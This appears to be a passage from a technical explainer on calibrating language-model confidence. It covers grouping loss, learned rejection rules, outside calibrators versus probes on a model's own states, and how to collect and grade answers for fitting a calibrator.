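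On real data, estimates of these terms depend on the choice of bins, as the ECE does. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, show that the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, look drastically different with 9, 10 or 11 bins. They instead use an algorithm that derives the groups from the data. It sorts the forecasts by confidence, starts with each in its own group, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the lower confidence was right more often. When no such pair is left, the accuracies of the groups form the best-fitting increasing curve.

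Applying this curve lowers the Brier score by the calibration term, and no other increasing curve could lower it more on the same answers. If the score falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, the developer can rule out rescaling as a useful fix. The drop on new answers would usually be even smaller, because the curve fits the noise in the original answers as well as the pattern.

### Finding what the score leaves out

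After rescaling, part of the remaining loss comes from answers that share a confidence value but differ in how likely they are to be right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this part the grouping loss. In their example, a perfectly calibrated cancer test gives a group of people a risk of 60%, but half of them could have a risk of 100% and the other half 20%. In the example of capitals and dates, the grouping loss is at least 0.09, the difference between the second and third rows of the table.

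The grouping loss is at least 0.09, rather than exactly 0.09, because the topic captures only some of the differences. A calibrator that could also tell right dates from wrong ones would reduce the remaining 0.1375. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that whenever a developer splits the answers at one confidence level into groups, the variance in accuracy between the groups is a lower limit on the grouping loss. They found grouping loss in existing image and language classifiers, especially on data that differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extended the analysis to models that generate text, where calibrated confidence can still be far off for certain types of question.

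A developer can use the same idea before building a calibrator. They can take graded answers with similar confidence, split them by topic, question type or answer length, and compare the groups' accuracy. With 150 answers on capitals and 150 on dates, the gap of 60 percentage points would be unmistakable, since its standard error is about four points. A five-point gap between groups of that size could easily be chance.

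Small groups make the gain look larger than it is. If every group has a true accuracy of 65% but contains only 25 answers, the observed accuracies will typically be off by nearly ten points, and their variance will produce an apparent resolution of about 0.009 when the true resolution is zero. The developer can avoid this by choosing the split on half of the answers and measuring it on the other half. Wide confidence bins also inflate the gain. If one bin covers everything from 0.5 to 1, accuracy varies inside it partly because the original score varies, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract that part.

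This test can show that a calibrator would help, but it can't show that no calibrator would. Even when two topics have the same accuracy, accuracy within each topic may vary widely with the wording of the question, the answer itself or the model's internal state.

Using a second model can also lose information. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of systems that can withhold predictions, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish rules that use only the input from rules that also use the predictor's output. An input-only rule can save money by filtering questions before the predictor runs, but it often performs worse because it can't learn where the predictor goes wrong. A calibrator that uses the answer but not the answering model's score has a milder form of this problem. Bröcker's result ranks two scores only when one contains all the relevant information in the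 other. If the calibrator's score reflects how hard the topic is and the answering model's score reflects how it splits probability between two dates, either could have the better Brier score.

The remedy is to give the calibrator the original score as one of its inputs. The best possible function of the score and the other inputs does at least as well as the best function of the score alone, because the other inputs can be left unused. A fitted calibrator can still do worse. Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted a small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, to decide when one model should pass an image to another. In one setting where the two models' relative accuracy was hard to predict, the network did well on the data used to fit it and poorly on new data.

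### Separate rules for answering and withholding

A second model can sometimes help even when it gets the same input as the first, because the two tasks may need different functions. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) analyses systems that learn a classifier together with a separate rule for withholding its output. Releasing a wrong answer gives a loss of 1, withholding an answer gives a loss of $k$, which is below 0.5, and releasing a right answer gives no loss. If the classifier's probabilities are the true ones, the best rule is to release an answer when its probability of being right is above $1-k$ (0.8 when $k=0.2$), so a separately learned rule adds nothing.

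Real classifiers come from a limited family of functions, so a threshold on the classifier's own score can be the wrong rule. Cortes and colleagues give an example with inputs on a line. The numbers used here are illustrative and not from their paper. Inputs run from 0 to 14. Below 4 the label is a coin flip, between 4 and 7 it is always negative, and above 7 it is always positive. A classifier limited to one cut-off does best with it at 7, and its confidence is the distance from that point.

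An input at 1 and an input at 13 are both six units away, so they get the same confidence, although the classifier is right half the time at 1 and every time at 13. An input at 8 gets much less confidence than either, although the classifier is always right there too. No threshold on the distance withholds only the inputs where the classifier is right half the time, and all of them. The rule "withhold everything below 4" does this, and it is as simple as the classifier.

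Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, give a geometric counterexample to a different design, in which a single classifier scores "abstain" as an extra class and withholds its answer when that score is the highest. In the counterexample, inputs are spread evenly over a disc crossed by two straight lines, one for withholding and one for prediction. On one side of the withholding line, both labels are equally likely. On the other side, the label depends only on which side of the prediction line the input falls. One linear function for prediction and another for withholding solve the problem exactly.

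The design with an extra class can't match this if all its scores are linear. To predict correctly, it needs scores of $f$ and $-f$ for the two labels, where $f$ is zero on the prediction line. It then abstains where its abstention score $g$ satisfies both $g\ge f$ and $g\ge -f$. These inputs form a wedge whose edges meet on the prediction line, but the region that should be withheld has only one straight edge inside the disc.

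The example shows that the extra-class design fails with linear scores. Mao and colleagues point out that a more complex abstention score would solve the problem, and a neural network could compute one. A threshold on the model's own confidence, which the example doesn't directly address, would also fail here because it would withhold predictions in a strip on both sides of the prediction line.

Mao and colleagues' experiments are closer to how developers fit calibrators. On three standard image datasets, they first trained a classifier and then fitted a withholding rule to it. This did consistently better than the best existing methods that use an extra class, while training both parts together did about as well as those methods.

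### Does a richer model remove the advantage?

These counterexamples depend on the classifier being too simple. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reuses one with 35 data points, in which a human takes over the points the system withholds. The most accurate straight line classifies 24 points correctly, but the system has to withhold 20 points to get 34 right overall. Another line classifies only 21 correctly but reaches the same total with 15 points withheld. With a straight line, it therefore seems better to train the classifier with withholding in mind. When Li and colleagues replace the line with a flexible curve, the conflict between accuracy and withholding fewer points disappears, because the classifier no longer has to do badly in one region to do well in another.

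Li and colleagues prove that if the family of functions contains the true average outcome for every input, the developer can train the predictor on all the data and work out when to withhold predictions afterwards. Training the two parts together then has no advantage. They still need a separate withholding rule because they mainly study predictions of quantities, and even a perfect estimate of the average price of a house doesn't show how widely prices vary around it. They fit this rule by using held-out data to estimate the predictor's error on similar inputs.

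In classification, the true class probabilities already include the confidence. As in the baseline result, a separate calibrator therefore has nothing to add if the model can represent those probabilities and training has brought it close to them.

Their experiments on predicting quantities are less one-sided than the theory. With about 30% of cases withheld, the best separately fitted rule had an average squared error of 6.9 on a Parkinson's disease dataset, against 11.7 for the best jointly trained network. On a dataset about aircraft wings, joint training did better, with 4.9 against 6.1. For language models, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of training a model to abstain comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. This fits Li and colleagues' view that joint training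 is seldom what matters.

### Models trained for a different goal

Large language models are far more flexible than a straight line, so the geometric examples are a weak reason to give them a calibrator. But the reply holds only if training also targets the probability in question, whereas language models are trained to predict text or to earn rewards.

Even with unlimited capacity and data, a model trained to predict web pages would give a misconception a probability of 0.6 if 60% of the pages answering the question repeated it, although the chance that the misconception is true is zero. Training on rewards changes the target again, towards always giving the most likely answer. A calibrator fitted on correctness labels is trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, so its target differs from the answering model's however large that model is.

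How much the calibrator gains still depends on the model. Many base models are already well calibrated over meanings, so their calibration term is small and most of any gain has to come from resolution. The loss argument for their calibration doesn't rule out such a gain, because it covers only functions of the model's own output, which Błasiok and colleagues call post-processing. Post-trained models tend to be overconfident, so correcting their overall level of confidence may help them a great deal, and the example of capitals and dates shows how much can still be gained after that.

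Recognising that a question asks for an obscure date takes much less knowledge than supplying the date, and this recognition alone cut the Brier score from 0.2275 to 0.1375. Telling a right date from a wrong one, however, may take as much knowledge as answering the question. A calibrator that knows no more history than the answering model will therefore tend to rank questions by difficulty well but rank competing answers to the same question badly.

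The extra information a calibrator needs may already be inside the answering model. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) fits a linear probe to the model's final internal state after it has processed the question and answer. The probe is deliberately linear because a linear classifier can compute little on its own. If it predicts correctness well, the information it uses was already in the internal state. The token probabilities come from the same pass through the model, so comparing them with the probe's predictions directly tests what the probabilities leave out.

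The same method shows why level and resolution need separate attention. It weights right and wrong answers so that both count equally in training, even when one is much rarer. If 90% of all answers are right, a group of answers that is 90% accurate should then get a confidence of about 0.5. The ranking can still be excellent, but the developer has to rescale the output before reading it as a probability.

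*Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on a fixed language model. The model, MT5 XXL, rewrote sentences so that readers could understand them outside their original passage. This task has many correct answers, so the model divides its probability among their different wordings. The researchers graded 2,000 outputs by hand, found 11% of them wrong, and trained a second large language model on these grades to decide which outputs to release.

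The second model cut the released error rate to 5.1% at 88% coverage. (The paper's text gives 90.6% coverage for the 5.1% error rate, but its table lists a 5.5% error rate at that coverage.) Even perfect decisions would have allowed only about 94% coverage. The answering model's own score allowed less than 64% at a similar error rate, so a separate model was worth having on this task.

Mohri and colleagues also trained the same second model on the same labels with ordinary cross-entropy, and it reached a coverage of about 64%, so the labels alone don't explain the result. The better version used a loss function that penalizes withholding an answer. Part of the gap may be noise, because the researchers set the cross-entropy model's threshold using about 250 answers, fewer than 30 of which were wrong. Each training run fits the better version to one trade-off between errors and coverage, so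 its output supports a decision to release or withhold an answer but isn't a calibrated probability.

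## Choosing which model should judge the answers

A developer can build a calibrator on the answering model or on an outside one. The choice depends partly on how much privileged knowledge answering models have, meaning information about their own correctness that they hold internally and an outside model cannot recover. If they have a lot, the best calibrators will use their internal states, and developers who see only text will get worse estimates. If they have little, any capable model can judge the answers, and one that knows more about the subject should judge them better.

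A separate model can predict whether an answer is correct by knowing the right answer or by recognising hard questions. The first method requires knowledge that the answering model failed to use, but even a model weaker than the one it judges can recognise hard questions.

### Using another model's probabilities

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose the token probabilities of GPT-4 and Claude. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tried using the probabilities of Llama 2, an open model, instead. GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered the same multiple-choice questions from 12 datasets. The study kept GPT-4's answers and used the probability Llama 2 gave its own answer to each question as the confidence in GPT-4's answer. Llama 2 never saw GPT-4's answer and may have chosen a different one. It was also less accurate, at 59% compared with GPT-4's 73.5%.

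The researchers ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy of the released answers over all levels of coverage. A random ranking would score 73.5%. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%, Llama 2's probability scored 82.1%, and a weighted average of the two scored 83.4%. The AUROCs, in the same order, were 0.65, 0.66 and 0.70, so most of the gain in discrimination came from combining the scores. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, and Llama 2's probabilities could rank the answers within that group. Giving Llama 2 a weight of 0.1%, which does little more than break ties, achieved 86% of the improvement.

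Llama 2 didn't see the answers it was judging, so its probabilities could help only by indicating which questions were hard. This works when the same questions are hard for both models. Shrivastava and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between the questions that GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got right. For the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a worse judge, the correlation was only 0.19. *Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction* (Yang et al., 2024) also reports that smaller, weaker models can predict whether a frontier model will answer a factual question correctly.

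*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* reports an experiment that separates a calibrator's ability to recognise hard questions from its ability to judge answers. The researchers replaced the answers in a calibrator's training data with wrong ones but kept the original correctness labels, so the calibrator could learn only which questions the answering model tended to get right. It did about as well as a probe on the model's frozen internal states, but much worse than a calibrator trained on the real answers. Both abilities therefore contribute to a calibrator's success.

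In the same paper, a calibrator built on Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than one built on LLaMA-2 7B itself. This is evidence against models having much privileged knowledge about their own answers. However, Mistral 7B is generally more capable, and its greater knowledge could have hidden a small advantage for LLaMA-2 7B in judging its own answers.

### Models judging themselves and each other

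Xiao and colleagues compared two models of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, as judges of their own and each other's answers. Both models answered MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and explained their answers in their own words. For each set of answers, the researchers trained a calibrator from each model, using about 10,000 graded answers and the same type of adapter, and tested it on about 3,500 others. One version of each calibrator received the question and the response, and the other received only the question. The table gives each calibrator's AUROC and the share of answers it correctly classified as right or wrong.

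| Answers from | Calibrator built on | Question only: accuracy | AUROC | Question and response: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

All eight calibrators had an ECE between 0.025 and 0.029, so they differed mainly in discrimination. When the response was included, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right and Llama got 78.3%. When they removed the response so that knowing the answer would no longer help, the two models did about equally well.

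The accuracy figures for the question-only version are weak evidence, although the paper emphasises them. Always predicting that Llama is right would be correct 78.3% of the time, slightly more often than either calibrator. The AUROCs are more informative. If each model had an advantage in judging its own answers, Qwen's lead over Llama should be larger on Qwen's answers than on Llama's. It was larger when the calibrators were given only the question (0.031 compared with 0.006), but smaller when they were given the response (0.054 compared with 0.087). The standard error of each AUROC is about 0.01, so these results rule out a large advantage but not one of 0.01 or 0.02.

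The more capable judge also did better in other comparisons in the paper. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 correctly classified 83.1% of the 4-billion-parameter version's answers, compared with 68.7% for a calibrator built on the smaller model. In a test without training, five models judged their own and each other's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge, with AUROCs from 0.79 to 0.84, and its lowest score was on its own answers.

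### One calibrator for several models

If a calibrator doesn't need to share the answering model's parameters, a developer can train one on the graded answers of many models. The Qwen3-8B calibrator described earlier learned from eight models in this way. Xiao and colleagues compared it with calibrators that also started from Qwen3-8B but each learned from only one model's answers. The shared calibrator had an average AUROC of 0.866 across the eight models, against 0.825 for the single-model calibrators, and it did better on every model. Average ECE was almost the same, at 0.024 for the shared calibrator and 0.026 for the single-model ones.

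| Answers from | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | P(True) from untrained Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 0.219 | 0.807 |
| | Confidence stated by untrained Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 0.160 | 0.805 |
| | Single-model calibrator | 79.2% | 0.017 | 0.857 |
| | Shared calibrator | 82.0% | 0.023 | 0.890 |
| Llama3-70B | Its own P(True) | 79.8% | 0.200 | 0.584 |
| | Single-model calibrator | 80.4% | 0.029 | 0.803 |
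| | Shared calibrator | 82.2% | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-32B (not used in training) | Its own P(True) | 87.0% | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| | Single-model calibrator | 87.3% | 0.022 | 0.876 |
| | Shared calibrator | 87.1% | 0.029 | 0.877 |

The paper doesn't name the model that produced the first two rows, but the 0.807 almost certainly comes from Qwen3-8B. Elsewhere the paper gives an AUROC of 0.82 when an untrained Qwen3-8B judges Llama3.1-8B's answers, and 0.67 to 0.72 when Llama3.1-8B judges its own. The two rows show how much training improved Qwen3-8B as a judge, but they don't compare the calibrator with Llama3.1-8B's own confidence. Only the P(True) rows for Llama3-70B, Qwen3-32B and a small model called Phi-3-mini compare the calibrator with the answering model's own confidence.

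The gain from the calibrator depended heavily on the answering model. Llama3-70B's P(True) ranked its answers barely better than chance, and the calibrator ranked them far better. Qwen3-32B, a newer reasoning model, already had an AUROC of 0.861, and the calibrator raised it by only 0.016. Most of Qwen3-32B's improvement was in calibration error, which rescaling might have reduced without a second model.

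The shared calibrator also learned from about eight times as many graded answers as each single-model one. After both kinds had trained until they stopped improving, the shared calibrator had an AUROC of 0.912 on Llama3.1-8B's answers and the single-model one had 0.894. The gap had shrunk from 0.033 to 0.018, so roughly half of the original difference came from the amount of training. The remaining gap suggests that other models' records are useful in themselves. The shared calibrator did better even on Qwen3-8B's own answers, scoring 0.867 compared with 0.835 for a calibrator trained only on Qwen3-8B's record.

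At a 5% released error rate, the shared calibrator gave 10.8% more coverage than a single-model calibrator. It also worked on Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data. Its AUROC there was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a calibrator trained on Phi-3-mini's answers and 0.643 for Phi-3-mini's own P(True).

The calibrator transferred less well to new questions. When trained on MMLU and applied to TriviaQA without further training, it ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers as well as a calibrator trained on TriviaQA did (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was higher (0.105 against 0.023). Rescaling its scores using 5% of the TriviaQA data, or about 700 answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031. A shift to a less similar subject could also damage the ranking, which rescaling can't repair.

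The shared calibrator appears to have used both knowledge of the answers and the difficulty of the questions. For Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.78 when it saw only the question, 0.85 when it also saw the letter of the chosen option, and 0.89 when it saw the full response. The last increase shows that the wording of a response is informative beyond the choice of option.

### Questions on which models disagree

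An outside model can match the answering model in these tests even if models have privileged knowledge of their own chance of success. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their data, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model can therefore use what it knows about its own chance of success to predict the other model's success fairly well.

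Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and have the same result on 800 of them. An outside probe that perfectly predicted its own model's success would be right about the other model on those 800 questions and wrong on the remaining 200. Its 80% accuracy would look respectable, although it had no information about what sets the other model apart.

Ashuach and colleagues tested for privileged knowledge with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They fitted linear probes that used each model's internal state at the last token of a question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. For comparison, they fitted probes to predict the same model's correctness from the internal states of the other two models, and of an embedding model (which turns text into a list of numbers), reading the same question.

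On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own states had no advantage over the best outside states on either factual questions or mathematics. Gemma's own states did have an advantage on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success. Gemma's advantage could therefore have come from representing the question better.

The researchers next tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, but still trained them on all the questions. If they had trained on this disagreement subset, an outside probe could have learned to detect whether its own model was right and predict the opposite for the other model, because exactly one of the two is right on each of these questions.

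On the disagreement subset, a model's own states predicted its correctness better than outside states in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. Using the model's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from each model's attempt to retrieve a fact from memory. There was no advantage in mathematics, and the outside probes were usually better on one set of school-level problems. The size of that difference is uncertain because the dataset had only 142 to 216 disagreement questions for each pair of models.

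The 5% figure does not mean five points of AUROC. With the larger Qwen-3-32B added as an outside source, the three original models' advantage, averaged across layers, was between 0.015 and 0.034 and was statistically significant in seven of the nine cases. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best outside ones. At the best layer the advantage was as high as 0.08, but Gemma's own states still reached only about 0.56. A model's privileged knowledge is therefore a weak predictor of whether it will be right on the questions where its results differ from its peers'.

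The disagreement subset also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. Any signal of the outside model's own success helps on questions where the models agree but misleads the probe where they disagree. The gap is still evidence of information specific to each model, because a probe that had learned only how hard the questions are in general would not have this problem. But the gap overstates what a developer would gain by replacing an outside probe, since the system has to handle all the questions and can't tell in advance which are in the subset. The full test sets are the better guide for setting a release threshold.

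Disagreement matters more when a system has to choose between two models' answers, because the choice affects the result only if one is right and the other is wrong. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to predict whether they could answer each question, then checked whether the more confident model in each pair did better. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation was only 0.037, and it disappeared for pairs with similar overall accuracy. A system that uses the more confident model's answer would therefore gain very little. However, their method tests only stated confidence, whereas Ashuach and colleagues found their signal in internal states.

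Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour is also divided. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behaviour from their past records better than those models predicted their own from the same records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behaviour and found no advantage in predicting themselves. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their later behaviour more than other models' explanations did, in all five model families tested. None of these results transfers directly to correctness, because a model could have private information about why it prefers an answer without having any about whether the answer is right.

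### Which model to use

A stronger outside model is usually the best judge if the developer can afford to run it on every answer. "Stronger" means better at the questions the system will face, so a model with a high general ranking may be the wrong choice for a specialised subject. The stronger model could also answer the questions itself, but judging can be much cheaper because a calibrator reads the answer and produces one token, while the average MMLU response in the data of Xiao and colleagues was 198 tokens long.

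An outside judge also avoids models' tendency to be more confident in answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found this extra confidence in both right and wrong answers. Training a judge on graded answers can correct this bias, so the bias matters most when the developer has too few graded answers for training.

If the developer can't train a strong outside model, they can include graded examples in its prompt. For each answer, Xiao and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen3-32B the five most similar graded answers and asked for its confidence as a percentage. On Llama3.1-8B's answers, this raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.833 to 0.862 and lowered its ECE from 0.161 to 0.103. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit in the same way. The method took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the trained 8-billion-parameter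 calibrator.

The answering model's internal states are a better choice when the developer can access them, the questions mainly test factual recall, and a second large model would cost too much to run. The answering model already computes these states, so a small probe adds almost no computation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on about 10,000 forecasts from each of two frozen GLM models and found that the probes were better calibrated than the models' stated probabilities. For mathematics, the results of Ashuach and colleagues give no reason to prefer the answering model's states to another model's.

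A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has privileged knowledge, because the model's states also contain ordinary information about the question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and fed those to the model. Probes on the resulting states kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* found that classifiers using general-purpose text embeddings could compete with probes on frozen states. As a baseline, a developer should therefore train an embedding classifier on the same labels. If it does as well as the probe, access to the model's internals isn't helping.

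Using both sources makes sense when an outside model has more knowledge of the subject but the answering model's states indicate whether it recalled a particular fact. The developer can give the probe's output to the outside calibrator as an extra input. The closest evidence is that mixing GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's probabilities worked better than using either alone, but both scores were untrained and one was very coarse. Internal states have less to add when the outside calibrator is well trained, and the small self-advantage on the disagreement subset suggests that the gain will be modest.

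A developer whose answering model is the strongest available can still train a weaker model to judge its answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 32,000 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. On new questions answered by these models, the calibrator had an AUROC of 0.863. The answering models' stated confidence scored 0.610, or 0.649 when combined with response length. A 0.8-billion-parameter version of the calibrator did almost as well as the full one, so the calibrator probably does not succeed mainly by knowing the answers.

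The calibrator did not rely on question difficulty alone either, since it still ranked right answers above wrong ones on 397 questions that some of the seven models got right and others got wrong. It also received the answering model's name, so part of this result may have come from favouring stronger models. Removing words such as "maybe" from the answers hardly changed the AUROC, so the calibrator wasn't simply detecting hedging. Hayes and colleagues found it weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where even correct answers contain qualifications. Its ECE was 0.107, so a developer should rescale its output before using it as a probability.

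Another option, which needs no training, is to average the judgements of several models. Moran and Whiting compared two ways of predicting whether a model would answer correctly: asking that model 20 times whether it could answer, and asking each model in the study once. The group's average had the higher AUROC in six of seven comparisons, and the seventh was almost a tie. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for Haiku itself.

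These judgements came before any answer existed, so the average can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. It is least reliable when many models share a misconception. To detect such cases, the developer needs graded answers from outside the group or a judge that can look up the facts.

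## Collecting graded answers and fitting the calibrator

A calibrator learns how often one particular system is right, so the developer has to fix that system before collecting any data. The work then goes in this order:

1. Freeze the answering model, its prompt and its sampling settings.
2. Have it answer questions like those it will face in use.
3. Grade the answers.
4. Divide the questions into a training set, a rescaling set and a test set.
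5. Fit the calibrator on the training set with a proper loss.
6. Rescale its output on the rescaling set.
7. Measure the result once on the test set.

The frozen setup includes the prompt because a new prompt can change both the answers and their probabilities. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with four styles of prompt. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the ECE of the model's own probabilities was 0.445 when the prompt also asked for a stated confidence and 0.235 when it included worked examples. A developer who changes the prompt later needs new graded answers, at least to check the calibrator.

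The training set should contain plenty of both right and wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which strong models answer 20% to 80% of questions correctly, and pooled the answers of several models. This gives the calibrator more mistakes to learn from, but accuracy in the sample no longer matches accuracy in use. The rescaling and test sets should therefore have the same mix of easy and hard questions as ordinary use.

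The developer also needs a rule for grading refusals, which Hayes and colleagues counted as wrong answers. A calibrator can easily learn to spot "I don't know", which may raise its AUROC without making it better at judging real answers, so the developer should also report results that exclude refusals.

A few thousand graded answers are enough for a useful calibrator. Hayes and colleagues' calibrator had an AUROC on text questions of 0.69 when trained on 500 text answers, 0.73 with 1,000 and 0.79 with 2,500. Adding answers to questions about images, on which strong models still make many mistakes, raised these figures to 0.73, 0.79 and 0.82.

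### Grading errors

Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The grader marks a share $a$ of right answers wrong and a share $b$ of wrong answers right. The probability that this answer gets a mark of "right" is then

$$q=p(1-a)+(1-p)b$$

and the calibrator learns $q$ instead of $p$. With $p=0.9$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, it learns 0.81. More data won't help, because 0.81 is the correct estimate of what the grader will do.

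The formula can be rewritten as a straight line, $q=b+(1-a-b)p$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, grading errors leave the ideal ranking unchanged, and the developer can recover $p$ as $(q-b)/(1-a-b)$. In practice, the error rates vary. A program that grades by exact match marks right answers wrong more often when their wording is unusual, so the calibrator learns to assign lower confidence to answers with unusual wording, which also makes the ranking worse.

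Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) published enough detail in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* to estimate both rates. They had BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, answer trivia questions. A program marked an answer right if it contained any accepted form of the reference answer, and people graded about 1,800 of the same answers. Taking the human grades as correct, $a$ was about 0.09 and $b$ about 0.01. Because 94% of the answers were wrong, even this small $b$ meant that wrong answers made up 15% of those the program marked right.

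Human grades are not perfect either. The chatbot answered "a whetstone" to a question about the tool used to sharpen a knife, but the reference answer was "steel". Two of the three annotators marked this answer wrong and one marked it right.

A test set with the same flawed grades can't reveal the problem. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used exact-match grades to fit rescaling curves to two models' stated confidence and to choose the rule with the best Brier score for each model and dataset. On 141 new answers, the chosen rules did better than the raw stated confidence under exact-match grades but worse under human grades. This is probably because exact matching marks some right answers wrong, which rewards any rule that lowers confidence. In a further test on 144 answers, the difference was in the same direction but smaller.

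Grading each answer several times with the same program doesn't solve this, since the program can repeat its mistake, as *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) also warns. Instead, a person should grade a random sample without seeing the program's marks. If the sample includes 200 right answers and $a$ is 0.1, the estimate of $a$ will have a standard error of about two percentage points. Hayes and colleagues audited 12,972 of their labels and found problems with only 18, which suggests that automatic grading can work well when questions have short, definite answers.

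### Keeping the three sets apart

If the answering model gives ten answers to a question, all ten belong in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the calibrator can learn from the training set that "1869" is the right answer to the Suez Canal question, then get credit on the test set for recognising it. It could also learn that this question is easy. Neither would help with new questions.

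Splitting the data by the exact text of the question may not be enough. Ulmer and colleagues grouped similar questions in TriviaQA and found one about where golf was invented alongside one about where it originated. The developer should look for such near-duplicates and keep them in the same split. Extra answers to the same question add less information than answers to new questions, so 1,000 answers to 100 questions leave more uncertainty than 1,000 answers to 1,000 questions.

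Questions from the answering model's own training data can make the calibrator overconfident on new questions. Suppose the model gets 95% of the training questions right, because it has memorised many of them, but only 70% of new ones. A calibrator fitted on the training questions learns to give about 95%, and it will look accurate on a test set from the same source. Ulmer and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 got 85% of their TriviaQA questions right, compared with 58% for Vicuna, a smaller open model, but they could not tell how much of GPT-3.5's lead came from having seen the questions before.

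The safest questions are private or were written after training ended, both for the model and for any language model the calibrator is built on. A calibrator built on a language model that has memorised the reference answers will judge answers more accurately on a public benchmark than in use.

### What the calibrator should read

Ulmer and colleagues compared calibrators given only the question with calibrators also given the answer. They used two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. The CoQA questions are about short passages.

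| Answers from | Dataset | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna 7B | CoQA | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | CoQA | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Including the answer in the calibrator's input helped in every case except GPT-3.5 on trivia, possibly because the small calibrator contained too little factual information to assess a much stronger model's answers. On CoQA, also including Vicuna's written reasoning lowered the calibrator's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74.

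Mielke and colleagues had run a similar comparison two years earlier. They trained a small network on BlenderBot's internal states, using 50,000 automatically graded answers. The chatbot got only 4.8% of the test questions right, so always guessing 4.8% would give a log loss of 0.193. Using states from the question alone reduced this to 0.180, and using states from both the question and answer reduced it to 0.165. They concluded that the question is almost as informative as both together, but by this measure it provided less than half of the improvement. The question-only version had the lowest ECE, 0.006, which is another example of a low ECE despite weak discrimination.

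Mielke and colleagues found no clear advantage in using the chatbot's internal states over text. BERT, a separate model that read only the words, had a log loss of 0.164. The researchers used the calibrator to control how the chatbot phrased its answers, adding "I'm not sure, but" when confidence was low. The share of confidently worded answers that were right rose from 14% to 39%.

Hayes and colleagues fitted a calibrator called Pinocchio to seven recent models. Blanking out the question reduced its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.805, but they did not retrain it for this test, so a calibrator trained to read only answers might do better. Removing the names of the benchmark and the answering model reduced the AUROC to 0.813, while removing only the model's name reduced it to 0.850. Users' questions don't come labelled with a benchmark, so 0.813 is probably the better guide to performance in use. The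 AUROC rose from 0.790 when the calibrator read the first 200 characters of each answer to 0.869 when it read up to 3,000.

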